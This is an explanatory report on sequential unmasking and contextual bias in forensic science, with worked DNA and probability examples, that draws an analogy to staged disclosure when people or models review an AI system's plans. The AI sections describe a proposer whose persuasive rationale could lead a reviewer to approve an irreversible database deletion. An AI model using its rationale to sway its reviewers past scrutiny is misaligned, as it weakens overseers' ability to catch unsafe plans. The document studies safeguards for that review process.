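# Sequential unmasking in forensic science and staged disclosure in the review of AI plans

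## Contextual bias and the problem of reviewing a plan with its reasons attached

Sequential unmasking is a forensic science procedure that controls the order in which an examiner learns about a case. The examiner studies the material from the crime scene and writes down a finding before seeing the suspect's sample. Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues proposed it for DNA laboratories in *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter to the Journal of Forensic Sciences. A reviewer deciding whether to approve an AI system's plan faces a similar choice about what to read first.

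In forensics, the problem can arise when a detective mentions to a fingerprint examiner that the suspect has confessed, and she then compares the prints. She has a smudged partial mark from a window frame and a clean print from the suspect's right index finger. Some ridges agree, and others are too blurred to call. One spot seems to differ, though it could equally be dirt or a slip of the finger.

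The confession contains no information about the ridges, but it gives the examiner a reason to expect a match, and that expectation may decide how she interprets the odd spot. If the spot is a real difference, the suspect did not leave the mark, but if it is dirt, she can continue the comparison. She could lean towards dirt without being dishonest or careless, and later sincerely deny that the confession had affected her.

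### Trace, reference and context

The mark from the window frame is trace evidence, material of unknown source from the crime scene. The suspect's print is reference material, a sample whose source the laboratory knows. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes a strategy common to many branches of forensic science, in which the examiner compares trace evidence with reference material suggested by a hypothesis about the crime and declares a match if the two are similar enough.

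When a laboratory compares paint from a wall with paint from a car, an instrument measures the chemistry, and anyone can inspect the measurements and the criterion for a match. With fingerprints and tool marks, an examiner judges similarity by eye. She puts no number on the similarity she sees or on the level she requires for a match, so either can shift without anyone noticing. Albright and colleagues give the example of an examiner who unconsciously lowers her threshold for a match after looking at photographs of mutilated murder victims.

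Contextual bias is a change in an examiner's finding caused by something other than the evidence under examination. It differs from random inconsistency, where two examiners may read a blurred fingerprint ridge differently by chance. Over many cases, random differences scatter in both directions. News of a confession pushes everyone who hears it in the same direction, so adding more examiners who have also heard it does not cancel the error.

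Fingerprint experts learn of a suspect's criminal history more than 40 per cent of the time, according to *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), a review of bias across the justice system. Dror identifies two other sources of bias within a case. The evidence itself can arouse anger or pity, for example when the victim is a child, and the reference material can direct the examiner's attention to features she already knows the suspect has.

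An examiner's expectations have little influence when a fingerprint is sharp and complete, and more when the evidence is unclear. Dror uses "forensic degrees of freedom" to mean the latitude for judgement that a task leaves to the person doing it, and argues that bias has more opportunity where the latitude is wider. Krane and colleagues point out that DNA analysts, too, often have to resolve ambiguities. Laboratories now test samples that contain DNA from several people, decayed DNA, or very little DNA, and the analyst must decide what is signal and what is not. In a later reply to a critic, Krane and colleagues repeat the forensic scientist Peter Gill's remark that ten colleagues who look at one mixture will probably come back with ten different answers.

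Dror thinks that telling examiners to ignore what they have heard fails, because much of the influence happens outside awareness and a deliberate effort to suppress it can even make it stronger. Long experience doesn't protect examiners either, in his view, because experts have firmer expectations than novices. Expert fingerprint examiners have reached conflicting conclusions on the same evidence when the surrounding story changed. If he is right, a remedy has to change what examiners know or when they learn it.

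### What an examiner needs to know

Task-relevant information is what an examiner needs to answer the question she was given, and all other case information is task-irrelevant. The material a stain is on is relevant to a DNA laboratory because it may determine how to extract the sample. A confession is irrelevant to a fingerprint comparison. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a former advisory body to the US Department of Justice, said that an examiner "should rely solely on task-relevant information when performing forensic analyses."

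A confession is real evidence, and a person whose only aim was to guess who touched the window frame would be foolish to disregard it. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a blog post on the Commission's view, puts this objection to withholding it in statistical terms. Statisticians often choose an estimator they know to be biased because its estimates tend to fall closer to the truth, and biasing information might likewise make an examiner more accurate. Albright and colleagues call this a persistent counterargument. They cite against it a model by William Thompson, a signatory of the 2008 letter, in which irrelevant information lowers thresholds and so markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person.

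Another, simpler reply is that the court will hear about the confession anyway. If the confession has already influenced the examiner's finding, the court counts it twice, because it believes it has two independent pieces of evidence when one partly depends on the other. Her job is to report what the ridges support and let the court combine that with the other evidence.

The suspect's own sample is hard to classify, because an analyst needs it to make the comparison, but it is also among the information most likely to bias her. A DNA profile records which variants, called alleles, a person carries at certain places in the genome, and a test on a small sample may fail to detect some of them. Suppose the suspect carries an allele that does not appear in a DNA mixture from the crime scene. An analyst who has seen his profile can attribute the missing allele to a failure of the test. If she had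 not seen his profile, she might have judged the sample complete, and the missing allele would then have ruled him out. Krane and colleagues warn that this kind of interpretation can produce false inclusions and make the statistics reported with a match misleading.

Dror describes the error as reasoning backwards, from the suspect to the evidence, and says it also happens outside the laboratory. For example, police may show a witness a security video and ask whether the person in it is a particular man. Dror thinks they should instead ask whether the witness recognises anyone. He also thinks jurors should listen to a recording before they get the transcript, because people who have read the words tend to hear those words in the recording.

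### Withholding, delaying, duplicating

There are three different things that a laboratory can do about suggestive information, and discussions of "blinding" often blur them.

A laboratory can withhold the information from the examiner permanently. This works for a confession, which the examiner never needs. Someone who knows the case must still decide what counts as irrelevant. Krane and colleagues give the job to a case manager, who knows the whole file, decides what to test and how, and passes on only what the examiner requires. They add that they do not want scientists blind to anything that would help them get reliable results from a sample. Withholding goes wrong when the case manager misjudges what would help.

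A procedure can also delay information that the examiner will eventually need, such as the suspect's sample. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the questioned document and forms an opinion of its letter forms before she sees any of the suspect's writing. The sample still informs her conclusion, as it should, but the delay lets her commit to an initial finding first. This works only if she writes that finding down, because an unrecorded first impression is easy to revise without noticing. She can change her mind after seeing the suspect's writing, but the record lets her and everyone else see that she did, and when.

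The last option is to duplicate the judgement by having a second person examine the evidence without the suggestive information. Laboratories use a form of this called blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. Duplication does not make the first finding less biased, but it provides a second finding to compare it with. It requires another expert's time and a rule for settling disagreements. Its value also depends on what else the second examiner knows. If she does not know her colleague's conclusion but does know that the suspect confessed, the two may agree because the confession biased them both.

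A laboratory can easily combine these measures by withholding the confession, delaying the suspect's print and having a second examiner repeat the comparison. It can also make the reference material itself less suggestive. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* mentions evidence line-ups, in which the examiner must pick the right reference sample from among several decoys. But evidence for one measure is not evidence for the others. For example, a study in which examiners never learn of a confession cannot show what happens when they learn of it late.

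### The reviewer of an AI plan

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Eric Drexler argued for an "open agency" model for using capable AI systems on large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. He wanted it to replace the picture of a single opaque agent that forms plans internally and then acts on them. Under open agency, generative models produce a range of proposals, independent critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen proposal in small steps under budgets and schedules. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that the same large model could in principle fill any or all of them. If one model both proposes and criticizes plans, much of any independence the critic has must come from what it is shown.

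In this report, the proposer is the system that writes a plan, and the reviewer is the person or model that judges it before anyone acts on it. The proposer usually supplies a rationale, which consists of its reasons, assumptions and predictions for the plan. Drexler assumes that plans should come with a rationale, and remarks in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection." He does not discuss when the reviewer should read it.

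Suppose a proposer plans to move a hospital's appointment records to a new database over a weekend and delete the old copy on Sunday night. In the rationale, the proposer writes that an archive holds a third copy, that a trial run finished without errors, and that every extra day with two live copies is a security risk. A reviewer who saw only the plan would probably question the deletion, because it cannot be undone and happens before any staff have used the new system. If she read the rationale first, she might accept the deletion as the sensible last step of a careful job and never ask whether anyone has tried to restore the archive.

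If the archive is sound, however, the rationale has told the reviewer something true that she needed, and without it she would have blocked a good plan. The same sentences can both inform her and win her over. In forensic terms, the rationale is more like the suspect's sample than the confession, because she needs it to judge the plan properly even though it suggests the answer. Withholding it altogether would deprive her of that information. Staged disclosure instead delays it, as sequential unmasking delays the suspect's sample. The reviewer sees the plan, records a verdict, and only then reads the rationale.

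A machine's assessment may influence people much as case gossip does. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that participants thought a face looked more like a perpetrator's when they believed the software had scored it as a close match, although the scores were random, and that random information about past crimes also swayed them. A similarity score is very different from a reasoned case for a plan, and the study did not test AI reviewers. Dror's general warning that software can be biased as well as people is a reason not to assume that such reviewers are immune.

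Forensic science is a possible model for reviewing AI plans because its examiners need information that can also bias them, and the field has addressed this problem with written procedures that people could test and debate. The debate began at once, and the published replies to the 2008 letter already contain the questions that anyone adapting these procedures to AI review would have to answer.

The biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence the reading of a crime-scene sample, but said nobody knew how often it did. Krane and colleagues answered that people see what they expect in so many settings that there was little basis for assuming DNA analysts were an exception. Their argument is a fair reason to suspect a problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

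Evidence that the bias exists does not show that changing the order protects the judgement. Wells observed that if laboratories adopted the new procedure, they would have no way of knowing whether it had done any good. An examiner might record a careful initial finding and abandon it as soon as the suspect's print appears, or keep a hasty one out of pride.

Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, feared that adopting a remedy before anyone understood the problem could create worse problems. Krane and colleagues replied that sequential unmasking had "virtually no cost" and that some laboratories already used it. They were thinking of DNA profiles, which an analyst can read without knowing whose they are. A plan may be harder to understand without its reasons, and a reviewer who has recorded a mistaken rejection then has to be willing to withdraw it.

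## How sequential unmasking works, step by step

The procedure in *Sequential Unmasking* begins once the laboratory has a DNA profile from the crime-scene sample. The case manager may supervise the work up to that point. The analyst (the DNA laboratories' term for the examiner) then takes over.

At first the analyst has only the crime-scene profile. She lists its alleles, estimates how many people contributed DNA, and judges how likely the test is to have missed some of their alleles, which is known as dropout. She then writes down which alleles would include a person as a possible contributor and which would exclude them.

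The case manager next reveals the sample of anyone whose DNA the laboratory expects to find, such as the victim in a sexual assault. The analyst accounts for the victim's alleles, works out which alleles the unknown contributor could carry, and again records the criteria for inclusion and exclusion. The laboratory also calculates how common people who meet those criteria are in the relevant populations. Nobody compares the suspect's profile until that figure is recorded.

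Krane and colleagues point to "cold hits" as proof that analysts can work this way. When the police have no suspect and search a DNA database, the laboratory has to interpret the crime-scene profile before there is anyone to compare it with.

### A small mixture, worked through

In an invented case, a laboratory tests a swab from a sexual assault at three places in the genome, though real tests cover many more. At each place a person has two alleles, one from each parent, and they may be the same. Laboratories name alleles by number.

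| Place | Alleles in the mixture | Victim | What the other contributor must carry | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 14, 15, 17 | 12, 15 | 14 and 17 | 14, 17 |
| B | 8, 9, 11 | 8, 11 | 9, with 8, 9 or 11 | 9, 10 |
| C | 20, 22, 23 | 20, 22 | 23, with 20, 22 or 23 | 20, 23 |

The analyst starts with the mixture alone. It has four alleles at place A, and nobody carries more than two there, so at least two people contributed. She records two contributors. The signals are strong, so she also records that dropout is unlikely, which means that anyone who carries an allele that is not in the mixture is excluded.

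Then she sees the victim's profile. The victim's alleles are all present, and any allele the victim cannot have contributed came from the other person. At place A, those are 14 and 17. At place B, only the 9 is left over, so his second allele is either another 9 or an 8 or 11 that he shares with the victim. The same reasoning applies at place C, where only the 23 is left over.

The laboratory then calculates what proportion of people would fit. Suppose that alleles 9, 14, 20 and 23 each make up 10 per cent of the population's alleles at their place, that 8, 17 and 22 each make up 20 per cent, and that 11 makes up 30 per cent. The chance that a random person carries 14 and 17 is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04, doubled because either parent could have supplied either allele. At place B, the chances of the three permitted combinations add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.06, or 0.11. At place C, they add up to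 0.07. If the three places vary independently, the chance of fitting at all three is the product of these figures, about 0.0003, or one person in 3,200.

Last comes the suspect. He has a 10 at place B, the mixture has no 10, and the analyst's own notes exclude him.

Suppose instead that she had his profile from the start. Five of his six alleles are in the mixture, and the missing 10 looks like a small flaw in a good match. She could easily decide that the test had failed to detect it, and so include him based on the same sample.

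If she also reports the figure of one in 3,200, she misleads the court, because that figure counts only people whose alleles all appear in the mixture. Once she accepts that an allele may have dropped out, anyone with a 9 at place B and a 23 at place C qualifies, whatever their other allele is at each place. At each place, 19 per cent of people carry the required allele, and the combined figure becomes about one in 690, which is nearly five times as many people as the reported figure implies.

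Because dropout does happen, an analyst who sees weak signals can record at the first stage that alleles may be missing. The suspect is then not excluded, but the statistic reported for him is the weaker figure of one in 690. If she uses the loose rule for the suspect and the strict rule for the statistic, the file will show it. How much this protects him depends on how specific her first note was, because she could later fit a great many suspects to a note that said only "some alleles may be missing".

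### Limits on second thoughts

Under the 2008 procedure, the analyst could revise her reading of the mixture as often as she liked after seeing the suspect's profile, provided she documented each revision. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) thought this too permissive in *Context Management Toolbox*, although four of the seven had signed the original letter. They wrote that a documented change may still come from bias, and that the requirement to document it "only makes that possibility more transparent." In the example, if the analyst noted that, after the comparison, she attributed the missing 10 to dropout, a later reader would know when she changed her mind but would still have to guess why.

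They did not want to forbid changes either, because a reference sample can alert an examiner to something she overlooked. Their revised procedure, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), keeps the 2008 order of steps and adds what they call a balanced restriction on revisions. "Linear" means that the reasoning runs from the evidence to the suspect and not back.

They describe several possible restrictions and leave the choice open. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of the whole analysis. It could also let the examiner add to her initial finding but not delete anything from it.

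Neither rule would help much in the DNA example. A single change is enough to include the suspect, so any cap above zero allows it. The rule against deletions also fails if the analyst looks at place B again, notices a faint blip at 10 and adds it to her list. It would likewise allow a fingerprint examiner to add a ridge detail that he "finds" in a smudged mark just after seeing it in the suspect's print.

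A more promising restriction depends on the examiner's confidence in each initial judgement, which she rates with a number, a phrase or a colour (green for certain, yellow for low certainty, red for questionable). She can revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, and her low rating helps justify the change. If she wants to reverse a judgement she marked as certain, the laboratory can require a blind review by another examiner or refuse the change. If the analyst had been certain that there was no dropout, a colleague who had never seen the suspect's profile would now have to read place B.

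Confidence ratings are also useful before any unmasking. If an examiner marks many of her judgements as doubtful, an expectation could strongly bias her reading of the sample. Dror and colleagues suggest that several examiners should assess such a sample independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference material. After the comparison, the laboratory can count how many confident judgements and how many doubtful ones the examiner changed. Dror and colleagues mention an FBI study of fingerprint examiners in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had substantively revised the initial analysis after seeing the reference print.

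The weak point is that the examiner sets her own ratings. If rating something "certain" limits her freedom later, she has a reason to mark everything yellow. The extra scrutiny of doubtful samples partly offsets this, since caution then has a drawback too. Dror and colleagues proposed all of these restrictions but reported no trial of any of them.

### Five levels of bias and the companion safeguards

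Changing the order deals with only some of the information that can bias an examiner. Dror and colleagues divide such information into five levels:

1. The trace evidence itself. A handwriting examiner needs the shapes of the letters in a threatening note, but she can't avoid reading the threat.
2. The reference material, such as the suspect's DNA profile.
3. Case information, such as a confession.
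4. Expectations that the examiner has formed from earlier cases.
5. The organisation she works for and its culture.

Sequential unmasking addresses the second level. It does little to help the handwriting examiner, and it does not change expectations formed in earlier cases. In a reply to a critic, Krane and colleagues cited a study of four crime laboratories in which, on average, more than 90 per cent of results connected a suspect with the crime scene or the victim. An examiner there has reason to expect a match before she opens the file, regardless of the order in which she sees its contents.

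Case managers are the remedy for the third level. CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019), an article from a US centre for forensic statistics, presents the case manager model and sequential unmasking as separate solutions. A laboratory could adopt a case manager and still let the examiner see both samples at once. Sequential unmasking would be hard without a case manager, though, because somebody has to hold the reference material back. Krane and colleagues worried that a case manager might accidentally leak information, and recommended an "information firewall" between the case manager and the examiner.

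FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI did not use blind verification. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) note in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* that the examiners who checked the identification already knew the first examiner's conclusion. The examiners had also compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone, and they knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. The Justice Department's inspector general found that confirmation bias had played a role. According to Dror, the FBI laboratory then put more emphasis on a linear approach, at least partly because of the inspector general's findings about circular reasoning.

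In an evidence line-up, the examiner doesn't know which of the reference samples belongs to the suspect, so her expectations cannot bias her towards him. If she picks a decoy, the laboratory learns of an error that would have gone unnoticed in an ordinary comparison with one suspect. With five decoys, an examiner who guessed would pick the suspect one time in six. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the biasing power of a reference sample at 4 out of 5 in the standard comparison and 2 out of 5 in a line-up. They attribute the improvement to examiners becoming more conservative, but a more conservative examiner may also miss some true matches.

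### LSU-Expanded and its worksheet

A pathologist determining a cause of death usually has no suspect's sample to compare with the body, so an instruction to examine the trace before the reference is of little use. The same is true of much crime-scene investigation and digital forensics. Dror and Kukucka (2021) generalised the procedure to cover such work in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*. They started from research in which people who received the same information in different orders reached different decisions.

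LSU-E keeps task-irrelevant information away from the examiner and orders the rest by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly an item might dispose her towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little the item's meaning could vary between people with different beliefs or knowledge. Relevance is how central the item is to her task. She begins with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist would therefore examine the body before reading the dead person's medical history, and a detective would watch the security video before reading witness statements.

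Dror and Kukucka also wanted to reduce noise, the random variation between one judgement and the next. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10 per cent of the time. A fixed order removes one possible cause of such variation, since two pathologists will no longer disagree merely because one read the witness statements first. But an examiner may still read the same blurred ridge differently on different days.

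Laboratories had to work out for themselves how to apply all this, so Quigley-McBride and colleagues produced a worksheet. The user, ideally a case manager, enters each piece of information and its source and rates it from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. The last two are objectivity and relevance turned round, so that a low number is always good. Items with low ratings go to the examiner early, and items with high ratings go late or never. The user also gives reasons for the ratings and describes any steps taken to limit the item's influence. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest ratings for common kinds of information, based on experiments in 16 forensic fields:

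| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, in the standard comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Results of earlier, similar cases | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Which side hired the examiner | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The worksheet's example is the Mayfield case. Mayfield's name had come up in a database search, which ranks its candidates by similarity. Under the proposed procedure, one analyst would run the search and shuffle the candidates, and a second would compare the prints in that random order. The second analyst would see the rankings only after her first analysis, and would have to document and justify any change of mind.

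### When the criteria conflict

If one item rates no higher than another on any criterion, and lower on at least one, it clearly goes first. By this rule, the crime-scene sample comes before every other item in the table except the last, which side hired the examiner. That item gets a subjectivity rating of 1 because it is a plain fact, while a crime-scene sample gets a 3 because it may be open to interpretation. If the worksheet were ordered by objectivity alone, the examiner would learn which side hired her before she looked at the evidence.

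LSU-E avoids this unintended result if a laboratory first filters information by relevance and then uses the other criteria to order what remains. Items can still tie, and the criteria can still conflict. For example, the suspect's sample and the results of earlier cases have equal biasing power, but the sample is more relevant and the earlier results are more objective. Adding the scores gives the sample 9 and the earlier results 10, and the lower total goes first, so the sample comes before the earlier results. If a laboratory cared a great deal about objectivity and counted subjectivity three times, the totals would be 17 and 16, and the order would reverse.

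Quigley-McBride and colleagues explain how to choose each rating, but their discussion of the worksheet gives no formula for combining the three. They suggest that a laboratory might set cut-offs and never show the examiner an item whose ratings exceed them. They don't set the values themselves, and they expect that universal ones will be hard to find. In the table, for example, a maximum of 3 for biasing power would rule out the suspect's sample, making the comparison impossible.

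This kind of conflict arises when a psychologist has to judge whether a child's account of abuse is valid and has both a recording and a transcript of the police interview. Otgaar and colleagues, in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, apply the three criteria and put the recording first, as the most objective and relevant item and probably the least biasing. Many of the legal psychologists they surveyed would start with the transcript, some because the child's visible emotion might sway them. LSU-E can be used to defend either order, because the recording is more accurate than a transcript, which sometimes departs from what people said, but also conveys more of the child's emotion.

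A deeper problem with scoring each item separately is that the order should depend on how one item affects the reading of the next. A score for the transcript alone cannot capture its effect on how someone later hears the recording. Quigley-McBride and colleagues themselves observe that a suspect's sample may have less biasing power once the examiner has analysed and documented the trace, in which case the rating that is supposed to determine the order depends partly on the order.

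For fingerprints and DNA this hardly matters, because examiners can follow the rule that the trace comes first without using scores. In pathology or psychology, the worksheet does not reliably produce a single correct order, but whoever uses it has to choose an order and give reasons, which a colleague or a court can then dispute.

### Published criticism

After the dispute over George Floyd's autopsy, other critics, Freeman and Strömmer (2021), asked in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* whether the people who apply LSU-E will hold back the right information. They propose a counterfactual test to identify biasing information. The investigator keeps the important facts of the case fixed, imagines different people as the victim and assailant, and asks whether the conclusion would change. If it would, the identities are influencing the result and should not be. This is a more definite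 way to assess biasing power than rating it from 1 to 5, but the investigator still has to judge relevance when deciding which facts to keep fixed.

When Otgaar and colleagues recommended LSU-E in 2024, they also referred readers to a forthcoming paper on sequencing. That paper, *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), reports an experiment that tested the effect of sequencing but did not challenge the three criteria themselves. In the experiment, 308 people, most of them with no experience of risk assessment, applied a standard scale that predicts whether a sex offender will reoffend. The scale put the offender's risk below average. Some participants also received unflattering details about him that the scale does not use, such as a lack of empathy with the victim.

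Of the participants who read those details before applying the scale, 76 per cent departed from its result in their own assessment of the risk, nearly always upwards. The figure was 72 per cent for those who read the details afterwards and 48 per cent for those who never saw them. Participants therefore departed from the scale less often when the details were withheld, but delaying the details made almost no difference.

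Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who had worked on LSU-E and its worksheet, published a commentary on the study. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) summarise and answer its objections in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride first objected that LSU-E excludes irrelevant information altogether, so an experiment that only delays it tests something else. They also criticised the experimenters for telling participants the correct score on the scale, which experts in real cases never learn, and for using a design that could not show how a judgement changes as information arrives.

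Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance about what is relevant, and so have wide freedom in what they use. They had announced the correct score so that everyone would start from the same baseline. They accepted that their design could not trace the process of change, and that they had not tested other elements of LSU-E, such as documenting changes.

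Kukucka and Quigley-McBride are right about what LSU-E prescribes, but their defence narrows its use, because a psychologist who has to read the whole file gets little help from a rule against showing her irrelevant material. The experiment also left out the part of LSU that matters most for staged disclosure. Participants completed the scale before they read the unflattering details, but they gave their own assessment of the risk only once, at the end, so they had no earlier judgment on record for the late information to change.

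## What probability theory says about masking and order

The order in which evidence arrives makes no difference to a perfect reasoner's conclusion. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is a basic objection to any procedure that only rearranges information. Sequential unmasking can be useful only if examiners reason imperfectly or if someone else needs the initial finding separately.

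### Why order drops out

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that the suspect left a mark are the same as a probability of 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true (he left the mark) than if its rival is (someone else did). To combine a trace with a confession, one multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of trace × likelihood ratio of confession

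The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers either item. The order of multiplication does not change the product, so an examiner should finish with the same odds whether they hear about the confession before or after the comparison.

Sometimes one item of evidence changes the strength of another, as when a suspect confesses only because the police have told him that his prints match. The reasoner then has to work out the likelihood ratio for the later item given the earlier one. The separate ratios depend on the order, but their product doesn't, because it is always the likelihood ratio for the two items together.

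All of this treats the evidence as fixed, but an examiner often has to decide what the evidence is. In the invented DNA case, the suspect carried an allele that the mixture lacked, and the analyst had to judge whether the test had missed it. A perfect reasoner would instead estimate how often the test misses an allele in a sample of this strength, say one time in 50, and reduce the odds that the suspect contributed by a factor of roughly 50, whether she saw his profile first or last. An ordinary analyst who has just seen five alleles match might unknowingly raise that estimate to one in 5, and so reduce the odds by a factor of only 5. If she writes down her estimate before she sees the suspect's profile, the profile cannot influence it, though the estimate may still be wrong.

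### Counting a confession twice

The other justification concerns the people who use the examiner's finding. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a formal test of what the examiner should know. Information is task-irrelevant if it changes neither the probability of the observed patterns given a common source nor their probability given different sources. A curved surface is relevant to a fingerprint comparison because it can distort the print. If the police seized a shoe six months after someone left a shoe print, the delay is relevant because the sole has worn since. A confession is task-irrelevant because it changes only the prior odds, which are for the court to assess.

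In an invented example, the prior odds that the suspect left the mark are 1 to 1,000, the trace has a likelihood ratio of 50, and the confession has one of 10. The two items are independent, meaning that once we know whether he left the mark, neither makes the other more or less likely. The correct posterior odds are therefore 0.001 × 50 × 10, or 0.5, a probability of 33 per cent.

Now suppose that the examiner factors in the confession without saying so and reports a ratio of 500 for the trace. The court assumes the 500 describes the ridges alone and multiplies by 10 for the confession, which brings its odds to 5, a probability of 83 per cent. Without anyone lying, the court has come to believe that the suspect probably made the mark, when the evidence, with the confession counted once, makes it more likely that someone else did.

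The examiner's private opinion was correct, since 500 is the right ratio for the trace and the confession together. Thompson calls this the "criminalist's paradox", in which irrelevant information makes the examiner more accurate and the legal system less accurate.

The argument depends on someone else combining the evidence later. If the examiner's verdict were the final decision, she would be right to use the confession. It is not obvious that anyone performs the court's role when a reviewer judges an AI system's plan. The court could also correct the error by dividing by 10 if it knew the confession had influenced the examiner, but she cannot disclose an influence she is unaware of.

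The court needs to receive the examiner's initial finding, labelled as such, because delay alone does not solve the problem. If the examiner records a ratio of 50, then hears about the confession and reports only a revised figure of 500, the court again arrives at 83 per cent.

Double counting does little harm when the trace evidence is very strong. With a likelihood ratio of a million instead of 50, the correct probability is 99.99 per cent and the double-counted one is 99.999 per cent. Double counting does more harm when several examiners work on one case, because their errors multiply. If five examiners each overstate their evidence by a factor of two, the court's odds are 32 times too high. In *A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias*, Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2022) found in simulations that minor biases early in an analysis can grow large by the time a court decides on guilt.

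### The value of not having known

Order can matter even to a perfect reasoner in one respect, because what a witness knew when he spoke affects how strongly his statement counts as evidence. Mortera and Thompson (2025) demonstrate this in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, using a hypothetical murder that closely follows a real Californian case. They model it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which, with a table of probabilities for each fact.

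A police officer sees a man running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer. The man has the victim's blood on his clothes. He says in his defence that he only witnessed the killing, and describes the killer as "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders make up about 1 per cent of the city's population. Blood from an unknown person at the scene has a DNA profile that is about 300 times more probable if that person is Samoan than if they belong to the other groups considered.

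Mortera and Thompson start from even odds of guilt, and the other evidence, including the blood on the suspect's clothes and his initial silence, raises the probability to 97 per cent. They then add his statement and the DNA result. The probability falls to 36 per cent if he did not know the result when he described the killer, but stays above 90 per cent if he did. This is because they assume that a guilty man who had not heard the result would have named a Samoan only 5 per cent of the time, whereas one who had heard it would certainly have done so.

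This is compatible with the multiplication rule. The court can hear the statement and the DNA result in either order and reach the same answer, provided it knows what the man knew. Mortera and Thompson apply this to an old philosophical dispute over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when it turns up after the theory than when the theory was built to fit it. They conclude that the strength of the support depends on whether knowledge of either the theory or the evidence could have shaped the other, and that neither kind of evidence is stronger in itself.

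They apply the same reasoning to contextual bias. A reported match is weaker evidence if the examiner was more likely to report one because she had heard that an eyewitness picked out the suspect. Masking therefore gives the court a finding whose likelihood ratio it can safely multiply with those of the other evidence. To do so, the court needs a file that records both what the examiner found and what she knew at the time.

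### Thresholds for declaring a match

Most American pattern examiners report a category, such as "identification", without a likelihood ratio, so context affects their reports differently. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, separates an observer's sensitivity from her criterion. Someone waiting for an important phone call responds to fainter vibrations than usual. She misses fewer calls and has more false alarms, but is no better at telling a call from a twitch. Albright notes that the recipient of a single verdict cannot know whether it came from a sensitive observer with a strict criterion or an insensitive one with a loose criterion.

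Thompson quantified this for fingerprints by fitting a model to the most extensive accuracy study of fingerprint examiners. In the model, the similarity an examiner perceives follows one bell curve for prints from different fingers and another for prints from the same finger. The different-finger curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which sets the scale. The same-finger curve has an average of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54, so the two overlap. Examiners in the study declared an identification when similarity exceeded about 2.97, an exclusion when it fell below 1.21, and an inconclusive result in between.

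The likelihood ratio of a reported identification is the rate of true identifications divided by the rate of false ones. It is about 500 at a threshold of 2.97, about 250 at 2.75, and only 38.7 at 2.0. Lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2.0 can raise the rate of true identifications only a little, because it is already high, but the rate of false ones rises from roughly 1.5 to about 22 per thousand comparisons of prints from different fingers. An examiner who relaxes her threshold after hearing of a confession therefore makes her identifications less informative, and she and the court may not realize it.

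Thompson then built a simple legal system around the model. An eyewitness correctly picks out 80 per cent of guilty suspects and wrongly picks out 30 per cent of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect and the examiner's result is inconclusive, the court convicts half the time. Otherwise it acquits. Thompson gives each correct verdict 1 point, each false acquittal −1 and each false conviction −10. The last three columns below give the score per 100 cases, depending on how many of the suspects are guilty.

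| Thresholds (identification / exclusion) | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Score, 10% guilty | Score, 50% guilty | Score, 90% guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 / 1.75 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 / 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.50 / 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 2.00 / 0.25 | 74.4% | 6.30% | 33 | 40 | 47 |
| 1.75 / 0.00 | 76.4% | 8.10% | 15 | 32 | 49 |

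As the thresholds fall, the share of innocent suspects convicted rises much faster than the share of guilty ones. Most of these false convictions come from inconclusive results rather than false identifications. Thompson lowers the exclusion threshold in step with the identification threshold, so more innocent suspects get an inconclusive result, and the court in his model convicts half of those whom the eyewitness has picked out. If the exclusion threshold stayed at 1.25 while the identification threshold fell from 3 to 2, false convictions would rise only from 1.6 per cent to about 1.9 per cent under the model's formulas. The steep rise in the table therefore requires context to make examiners reluctant to exclude as well as ready to identify, and a court that will convict on an inconclusive result. The value of a reported identification falls even if context only makes examiners readier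 to identify, and however the court treats inconclusive results.

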